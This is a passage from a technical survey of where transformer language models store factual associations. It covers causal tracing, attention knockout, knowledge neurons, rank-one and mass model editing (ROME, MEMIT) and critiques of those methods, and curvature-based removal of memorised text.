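$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

A large indirect effect means that the activation carries information about the subject that the answer depends on.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The noise they added to the subject's name had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. It lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. Restoring a vector in the last layers at the final position necessarily brought the answer back, because the model makes its prediction there.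 The other effective place, surprisingly, was the last subject token. Restoring the single stream vector there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss, although the rest of the name was still noisy.

A stream vector contains the output of every earlier layer, so this result doesn't show whether the effect comes from feed-forward layers or attention heads. The researchers therefore restored the outputs of one kind of layer at a time. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, the group of feed-forward layers with the largest indirect effect reached 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the final position, where restoring ten attention layers around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5 per cent.

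A further test, called severing, checks whether the feed-forward layers use the restored vector. The researchers again restored the stream vector at the last subject token, but froze the feed-forward outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The feed-forward layers in between must therefore add something necessary for the answer. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this contrast.

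Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle feed-forward layer takes a vector identifying the subject and returns some of the subject's properties. These properties accumulate in the stream, and attention heads in the upper layers copy them to the final position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact.

Averages over 1,000 facts hide some exceptions. When GPT-2 XL placed Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". When it correctly gave the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than the recall of a stored triple about her.

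### Three steps from subject to answer

Causal tracing locates important activations, but it doesn't follow information from one position to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed it by blocking attention between positions. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. For each model, they chose about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". To stop one position from reading another, they set the attention score between the two to minus infinity, so that its weight after the softmax was zero. They did this for all heads in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J.

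Preventing the final position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent, with the greatest loss when attention was blocked in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest loss in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

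The 60 per cent drop is partly an artefact, because the subject often includes the first token of the prompt, and blocking that token does damage whatever it is. This fits Elhage and colleagues' description of resting tokens, where heads put their attention weight when nothing matches. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, blocking the subject caused a drop of up to 40 per cent.

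They then examined what the vector at the last subject token contains when the final position reads it. They projected the vector onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to almost 50 per cent. The average of the subject's token embeddings gave only 4 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 12 per cent in GPT-J, so the layers in between added most of these words. In GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Those for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so the vector evidently holds loose associations as well as facts.

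Most of this enrichment depends on early feed-forward layers. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the last subject token lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention in the same way lowered it by less than 30 per cent. Meng and colleagues had emphasised the middle layers, but in these experiments much of the enrichment depended on earlier ones.

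In the last step, attention heads extract the answer. Geva and colleagues projected the combined output of the heads in each layer at the final position and checked whether its top token was the model's answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts and 77 per cent of the GPT-J prompts. For feed-forward outputs, the rates were 31 and 41 per cent. Blocking the subject reduced the rate for attention in GPT-2 XL from 68 to 30 per cent, and blocking the relation reduced it to 32 per cent.

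The subject has to be enriched before the fact is extracted. When heads in later layers received the subject's vectors from an early layer instead of the current ones, extraction fell by up to half. Using early vectors for the other words reduced extraction much less. This matches well the common account that feed-forward layers supply what the model learned about the subject, and heads move the relevant part to where the model uses it.

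### What the extracting heads add

The heads seem to do more than copy. In the subject's projected vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens, yet it ranked first in the attention output. The fact may be stored in the feed-forward layers, in which case the vector at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" already contains basketball, in a form that the head's OV map translates for the output matrix. Alternatively, the feed-forward layers may only combine the two names into a code for one person, and the fact may be stored in the head, whose OV map links that code to basketball. The OV map is linear, but it can store such links if each person has a distinct code.

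The rise in the attributes rate favours the first explanation, because many words about the subject already rank high in its vector before the late heads read it. But Geva and colleagues also found associations in the heads' own weights. For each head they computed the same kind of table as Elhage and colleagues, with the token embeddings as the rows of a matrix $E$:

$$G = E\,W_V W_O\,E^{\top}$$

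For 30 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, at least one attention head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. One head maps "iPod" to "Apple", and another maps "Korea" to "Seoul" and "Norwegian" to "Oslo". Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their strongest mappings include hundreds of such pairs.

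A head that turns France into Paris would refute the strict exclusivity claim, and a head that maps Korea to Seoul is very close to that. Two features of the method weaken this evidence. First, $G$ describes what a head would do with a bare token embedding, but heads in the upper layers read enriched vectors. Second, $E$ appears twice in the formula. If $W_V W_O$ were the identity matrix, $G$ would rank tokens by the similarity of their embeddings, and "Korea" and "Seoul" probably have similar ones. Part of the association may therefore be in the embedding matrix rather than in the head. The same could be true of a head that maps "Sven" to Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, which is at most an association between a first name and a region.

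### Answers as sums of partial contributions

The three-step account suggests that the final position requests one attribute and receives it. In *Summing Up the Facts*, a study mainly of Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a less selective process. They split each head's effect on the answer's score according to the token the head reads. Ignoring the last rescaling, the token at position $j$ contributes

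$$a_{i,j}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot e_w$$

to the score of answer $w$ at the final position $i$, where $e_w$ is the answer's vector in the output matrix. If the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, averaged over prompts with the same relation, the researchers called the head a subject head. If the ratio was reversed, they called it a relation head, and they called the rest mixed heads.

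Subject heads extract the same attributes of a subject regardless of the relation in the prompt. One of them promotes "basketball" when it attends to Michael Jordan's name, even in the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads attend to the relation instead. For "is in the country of", they promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Replacing the outputs of the top few relation heads with those from other prompts did not reduce performance on average. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

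Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation. The vectors at the relation's tokens usually already contain some information about the subject, so even the part of a mixed head's output that comes from the relation often favours the right answer. Feed-forward layers at the final position behave more like relation heads, promoting many possible answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one.

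The right answer gets the highest score because only it is promoted by both groups. Suppose that for "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads and feed-forward layers together add 2.5 to "Italy", "Spain" and every other country. Either group alone would leave "Italy" tied with at least one other word, but together they give "Italy" 4.5, "Spain" 2.5 and "Rome" 2. After the softmax, "Italy" is about 7 times as likely as "Spain" and 12 times as likely as "Rome".

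This sum closely resembles Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction. The main difference is that their heads store the facts, while the subject heads in Pythia read from a subject vector that earlier layers have enriched. In both cases, no component has to look up the subject and relation as a pair.

The mechanism also offers a partial explanation for the reversal curse, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". Strengthening the path that enriches A and extracts B does not strengthen a path from B to A. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect. They studied a small set of hand-written prompts and kept only those where the answer was among the model's top ten tokens, so their study doesn't establish how often models rely on sums of this kind.

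### Interference among the contributions

When many contributions add up, some of them are noise. In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this noise in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model doesn't rescale its vectors, so every score is exactly the sum of contributions from three paths: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the feed-forward layer.

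After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E", but none of the three paths ranks "E" first. The top prediction is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the feed-forward layer. "E" ranks first overall because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The model is completing a word here rather than recalling a fact about the world, but the arithmetic is the same as in the Colosseum example.

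The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training text. The direct path covers almost 17 million pairs (4,096 tokens by 4,096 possible next tokens) with only about 2 million parameters. The model can't set each connection separately, so learning useful connections also creates unintended ones. This is another case of crosstalk, here in the weights between tokens rather than in a recalled value.

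Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's predictions and, for some connections, whether removing them raises or lowers the model's loss. The weight for "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest connections from "IN", because other paths almost always outweigh it, and its small effect made the predictions worse. They expanded the whole model into 331 million such connections, partly by replacing its feed-forward layer with a transcoder. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss only from 3.38 to about 3.39.

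A strong entry in a table such as $G$ therefore does not by itself show that a model uses the association. The entries that Geva and colleagues counted are better evidence than most, because the researchers considered only cases in which attention had just promoted the same answer. A stronger test would be to remove the connection from "Korea" to "Seoul" and check whether the model gets worse at questions about Korea.

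### Two lookups in a row

Recall can also take more than one step. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model must get it from its weights before it can find the capital. The researchers replaced the feed-forward layers with transcoder features and drew an attribution graph, a map of how the active features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that promote the names of capitals to raise the score of "Austin".

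To test whether the model used the intermediate step, the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento". This swap would not have affected a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the answer depends at least partly on the intermediate step.

The features that promote capitals work much like the relation heads in Pythia, so sums and chains can occur in the same answer. But the graph uses fixed attention weights from the original run, so it shows what passes through the heads and not why they attend to particular positions. The Dallas case is therefore better evidence about stored associations than about matching.

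### Results from other model families

Most of the tracing results above come from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia, which all date from 2023 or earlier. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they used 100 facts that it predicted correctly and focused on the last subject token.

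In the restoration test, most GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern, with the strongest effects in early feed-forward layers. In Qwen models, early attention also had strong effects, and in Qwen-2.5-1.5B it mattered more than the feed-forward layers. A knockout test gave similar results. The researchers switched off five consecutive attention or feed-forward layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject, including near-synonyms as matches. In Qwen models, switching off early attention greatly reduced this number.

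The severing test disagreed. Choe and colleagues identified the layers in which the effects of each kind were most concentrated, and then froze those layers' outputs at their noisy values while restoring the subject's stream vector:

| Model | Loss of effect with attention severed | Loss of effect with feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
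| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on feed-forward layers about as much as LLaMA does. The DeepSeek model isn't independent evidence, because it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. A similar DeepSeek model built on LLaMA followed the LLaMA pattern. We can't infer from these results how DeepSeek's own large mixture-of-experts models recall facts.

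Choe and colleagues attribute the low figures for attention to information passing through other heads when one layer is blocked. The design of the severing test may also lower them, because it restores only the vector at the last subject token and leaves the rest of the name noisy. Attention heads at that position still read the noisy tokens, so much of their output is already wrong, and freezing it at its noisy value changes little. A feed-forward layer at the same position receives only the restored vector, so freezing its output discards a good result. The test would therefore favour feed-forward layers even in a model that stored facts equally in both. This bias also weakens the contrast Meng and colleagues found between the two kinds of layer in GPT-2 XL, but not their finding that the feed-forward layers are needed.

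The difference between families is also less clear than the main comparison suggests. Early attention had strong effects in GPT-2 Large under restoration and in LLaMA-3.2-3B under knockout, and one of the DeepSeek models built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared feed-forward layer width, the number and type of attention heads, the tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these explained where the effects were concentrated.

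### Needed here or stored here

Experiments by Choe and colleagues directly support only the claim that Qwen models need their early attention layers to recall facts. The researchers conclude that these layers store a substantial part of the models' facts, but the layers may just deliver the cue to a memory elsewhere.

Early attention combines the tokens of a multi-token name, as Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B. If a researcher blocks it at the end of "Michael Jordan", the feed-forward layers there receive only "Jordan", which could be the country. Words about basketball then disappear from the subject's vector, even though no stored fact has changed. In the restoration test, inserting clean attention outputs gives the feed-forward layers the missing first name. Combining name tokens alone could therefore produce large effects for early attention in both tests.

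Meng and colleagues had already encountered this ambiguity when they found that early attention at the last subject token mattered more in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might store more of the facts in those models, or that a model with fewer layers has to read the subject's name in only one or two of them.

Choe and colleagues tested whether name assembly explains the importance of early attention in Qwen. They built 100 sentences with single-token subjects, so there was no earlier part of the name to fetch, and repeated the restoration test. Early attention was still more important in the two Qwen-based models than in the GPT family, which counts against name assembly as the whole explanation. In all the models they tested this way, the token right after the subject also became more important, perhaps because a one-token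 name gives the model fewer positions at which to gather what it has learned about the subject.

But the single-token result doesn't establish storage in attention either. A head can attend to its own position, so its clean output can carry a transformed copy of the subject's original embedding. Inserting that output into a noisy run restores the subject's identity for the layers above, and the feed-forward layers could then look up the fact as usual. The 84 per cent loss when Choe and colleagues severed Qwen's feed-forward layers fits this explanation, but the severing test's bias prevents a firm conclusion.

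The same doubt applies to feed-forward layers. Those at the last subject token could be necessary because they recognise a name, while the facts about its bearer enter the stream elsewhere. The evidence from GPT-2 XL shows more than that these layers are necessary. The subject's averaged token embeddings contain few words about it, the later vector contains many, and most of them disappear when the early feed-forward layers are turned off. This is how a memory should behave, since it should return information that its cue did not contain. However, the early layers might only recognise the subject, which would let other layers add the words.

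To test Qwen's attention by the same standard, researchers could give early heads a clean subject, freeze the feed-forward layers at their noisy values, and check whether facts about the subject appear in the heads' output. If only the subject's identity appeared, the heads would be supplying the cue. If the facts appeared too, and a linear map of the embeddings alone could not account for them, attention would have to store some of the information.

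All these experiments change activations and leave the weights unchanged. Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of a feed-forward layer directly, but Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can also succeed in layers that tracing does not identify.

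## Changing or removing weights to find out where facts are stored

If a model stores (France, capital, Paris) in certain weights, changing those weights should change its answer about the French capital and little else. Changing other weights should work less well. Editing experiments have mostly tested the first prediction, often with success. Researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina tested the second in 2023 and found little support for it.

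### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons that express a fact. They used BERT, an older kind of transformer that fills in blanks, in a version with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons per layer. For a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they took about nine differently worded prompts and scored every neuron on each. If $P(w)$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's coefficient is $w$, and $\bar w$ is its normal coefficient, the score is

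$$\bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the coefficient rises from zero to its normal value, so it equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability lost when the neuron is switched off.

The researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most of the prompts. This step should remove neurons that respond only to the wording of one prompt. About four neurons per fact remained, mostly in the top layers. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and pairs with different relations shared almost none.

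Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31 per cent. Neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The drop is partly expected, because the score used to choose the fact's neurons already measures roughly this loss. The right answer also keeps most of its probability. For example, a 29 per cent drop would take "Dublin" from 0.50 to about 0.36.

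Sentences from the web provide a more independent test. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences that call Dublin the capital and weakly to sentences that mention Dublin only as a place in Ireland, so they seem to depend on the relation as well as the two names. But Dai and colleagues measured the neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. Neurons there may only promote an answer that other parts of the model have already retrieved.

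To replace a fact, the researchers subtracted the old answer's embedding from the values of the fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer then ranked first in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the values of 20 neurons to zero, and measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. When they targeted places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 for that relation and by only 1 per cent for others. The effect was selective, but with a perplexity of 1,450, BERT could hardly have predicted most of these birthplaces correctly even before the change. For citizenship, which it predicted much better, perplexity rose only from 28 to 38.

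An intervention can also look selective because it has little effect. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared ways of finding knowledge neurons in models that process images and text. The interventions that disturbed other knowledge least also suppressed the target knowledge less effectively.

### Deriving the ROME edit

In Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory $W$ instead of looking for single neurons. The key here is the whole list of neuron coefficients at the last subject token, and the value is the vector that the layer outputs at that token. A fact can therefore involve every neuron in the layer.

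Suppose the key $k_*$ should return a new value $v_*$, while the outputs for all other keys change as little as possible. Let $\Delta$ be the change to $W$, and let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the difference between the desired output and the current one. The task is to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = r$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to minimise something under a condition, gives

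$$\Delta\, C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}, \qquad C = \sum_j k_j k_j^{\top}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be determined. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $C$ gives $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, and the condition $\Delta k_* = r$ then fixes $\Lambda$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is a single column times a single row. Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that $W$ already stores its old pairs with the smallest possible squared error.

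The memory for France and Japan shows what $C$ contributes. Its matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and it returns (1, 0.6) for France and (0.6, 1.0) for Japan. To make France return Tokyo, (0, 1), the output must change by $r = (-1, 0.4)$. The plain update ignores the other key and adds $r k_*^{\top}$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

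France now returns (0, 1), but Japan's output has changed from (0.6, 1.0) to (0, 1.24). The keys for France and Japan have a dot product of 0.6, so Japan's output moved by 0.6 times $r$.

With $C$ computed from both keys, $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to Japan's key. The corrected update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0.75\\ 0.4 & -0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

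France again returns (0, 1), and Japan still returns exactly (0.6, 1.0).

This works perfectly only because the memory has no more keys than dimensions. If we add a third key for Italy, (0.8, 0.6), no update can change the output for France without also changing the output for Japan or Italy. The best compromise moves Japan's output by −0.17 times $r$ and Italy's by 0.22 times $r$. A layer that stores more associations than it has dimensions will always have such side effects, though they may be small.

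The stored keys in a real model are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. They compute $k_*$ by averaging the neuron coefficients for the subject when it follows various short random texts. They use gradient descent to find $v_*$, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs that vector at the last subject token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "[subject] is a". The search depends on the rest of the model, which has to turn the vector into the new answer.

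### One edit, and ten thousand

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, and they repeat this check on paraphrases. To check for side effects, they test neighbours, which are other subjects that share the true answer. For Curie, these would be other physicists, for whom "physics" should remain more probable than "medicine".

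ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many edits at once with a method called MEMIT. The scores below are percentages:

| Model and method | Success | Paraphrases | Neighbours still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge neurons, one edit | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
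| GPT-2 XL, ROME, one edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME, one edit | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

A single ROME edit nearly always changes its target and lowers the score on neighbours by only about three to four points. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in the same field as before. The edits are weaker on paraphrases than the success rates suggest. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was on average 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edited prompt, but only 63 points more probable on paraphrases.

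When the researchers applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, all three scores ended near 50 per cent, about what one would get by guessing between the two answers. MEMIT avoids this collapse by computing all the edits together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ are the required changes in output, the update for one layer is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

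Here $C_0$ represents the associations already in the layer. It is again estimated from ordinary text, and a weight sets how strongly it counts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, but ROME requires the exact new value, while MEMIT uses a least-squares compromise between the new value and the existing associations. In the memory for France and Japan, with $C_0$ computed from both keys, the MEMIT formula changes the output for France to (0.5, 0.8), halfway between the old value and the requested one, and again leaves the output for Japan unchanged.

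MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the vector the residual stream should contain at the last subject token after layer 8. It then edits the layers in ascending order, and each layer supplies an equal share of the change.

Making edits one after another remains a problem. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. The neighbour score fell continuously, and the model lost some of the earlier edits, though with ROME it lost almost three times as many. One possible reason is that the matrix $C$ in ROME's formula comes from a fixed sample of text, so it does not specifically protect earlier edits, and each new edit can shift their outputs slightly.

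### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, within the range where they had found strong effects with causal tracing. They took this agreement as evidence that the feed-forward layers in that range store the facts.

But the agreement is between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect for that fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice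 of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

One weakness of the comparison is that ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases and neighbours, when they used GPT-2 XL, and when they replaced ROME with MEMIT or a constrained form of ordinary training.

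They then tried tasks that should depend more on where the original fact is stored, such as strengthening the fact or erasing it by lowering the probability of the right answer. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. It helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task designed to resemble tracing. Even then, editing an early or middle layer regardless of the tracing results worked better than using them to choose the layer.

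Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layer 5 adds (1, 0), the vector for Paris, to the stream at "France". If an edit makes layer 9 add (−1, 1), the sum is (0, 1), the vector for Tokyo, and the model answers "Tokyo". Layer 5 still adds the vector for Paris, so the edit has changed the answer without removing the stored fact or showing where it is stored.

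Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, which is consistent with the success of edits in many places. But on that view, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the new fact, not that it held the old one. ROME's formula doesn't show where the old fact was stored either, because it can make almost any matrix return a chosen value for a chosen key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several linear maps in Mamba, a language model without attention heads, on the ground that any linear map can count as an associative memory. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements by editing a default layer, without any tracing.

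Hase and colleagues do not dismiss tracing, which shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact and correctly identified the last subject token as a good place for edits. But their results weaken a common argument, in which researchers locate a behaviour, edit the model there and treat a successful edit as confirmation of the location. To support that conclusion, the experiment also needs a control edit elsewhere in the model.

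### Grammar, synonyms and related facts

The same methods also work on grammar. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched BERT for knowledge neurons that make "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. They found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which had not been part of the search. By the researchers' measures, these grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts and were in the same top layers.

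The plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off the neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, they cite success rates of 1.7 to 47.9 per cent for knowledge-neuron edits, depending on the model and the test.

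ROME changed the requested answers almost every time, so Niu and colleagues tested whether related answers changed too. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as Canada's capital, the model wrote that the capital of Canada is Rome, but with the statement reversed, it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of facts, both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited prompts.

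Editing a fact also often fails to update the facts that follow from it. If an edit changes the university someone attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing methods passed about 50 per cent of such tests, compared with 90 per cent of tests that simply paraphrased the edited fact.

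They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. This is a strong objection to the idea that an edit replaces everything a model has stored about a fact. It is a weaker objection to the claim that these layers store associations, because associations can be of any kind, including grammar and word pairings. If a layer spreads each fact over many neurons, as the efficient constructions of Nichani and colleagues do, that would also explain the low success of knowledge-neuron edits.

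The method itself plausibly explains the failures with synonyms and reversed statements. ROME changes the output for one subject's key and is designed to leave the outputs for all other keys unchanged. "Tooth pain" has its own key, so the correction by $C$ tends to preserve its old output too. A prompt that starts with "Ottawa" doesn't produce the edited key for "Canada" before the model has to answer. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction, and the reversal curse suggests that models often learn facts that way too.

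Niu and colleagues accept Hase's finding that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but unlike Hase, they blame methods that change only feed-forward weights. They think an edit would have to change the whole path a fact takes through the model, including attention heads. This would be hard to do because researchers have traced such paths for only a few tasks.

### Removing weights that few texts use

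A different approach removes weights without first choosing a fact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop models from reciting training texts word for word. They sorted the directions in each feed-forward matrix by loss curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction.

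For a single memorised text, the curvature is high because a small change in the right weights stops the model from reciting it. But different texts depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorised text and zero for 999 others, while a second has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1. Directions used for individual memories therefore look flat when averaged across a large body of text, while those used for general skills have higher curvature.

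Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the researchers approximated it. For each matrix they collected two covariance matrices from about 20 million tokens: $A$ for the activations that enter it and $G$ for the gradients at its output. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the weights split into components

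$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\; u_i v_j^{\top}$$

and the curvature of each component is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The method keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest.

Merullo and colleagues compared how OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, responds to memorised passages and to ordinary text. At the input to layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised passages, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to ordinary text. Deleting the low-curvature components reduced recitation. The deletion worked about as well as a competing method on the passages that method had been trained to remove, and it removed far more of the memorised text that neither had targeted. The resulting model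 also predicted text better than the one edited with the competing method.

The deletion also made the model worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but it had little effect on logical reasoning or on questions whose answers are in the prompt. This is good evidence for the storage claim, because removing parts of the feed-forward layers damaged knowledge in the weights much more than the use of information in the prompt. The method also avoids the problem with override, since it only removes components and does not write a new answer. But the researchers edited only feed-forward matrices, so the experiment doesn't show what attention heads store. The damage to arithmetic also means these directions hold more than facts. Merullo and colleagues think the directions serve narrow, specialised functions in general.

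ROME is mathematically connected to this finding. It multiplies a key by $C^{-1}$, which enlarges the key's components in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. ROME therefore tends to write new facts into little-used directions, and the deletion method removes many such directions. The connection is only partial because curvature also depends on the gradients.

However, low curvature doesn't identify individual memories. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature in image generators with respect to the input instead of the weights. The measure gave a signal of memorisation in the model as a whole but could not reflect the copy count of individual samples.

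### Deleting hazardous knowledge

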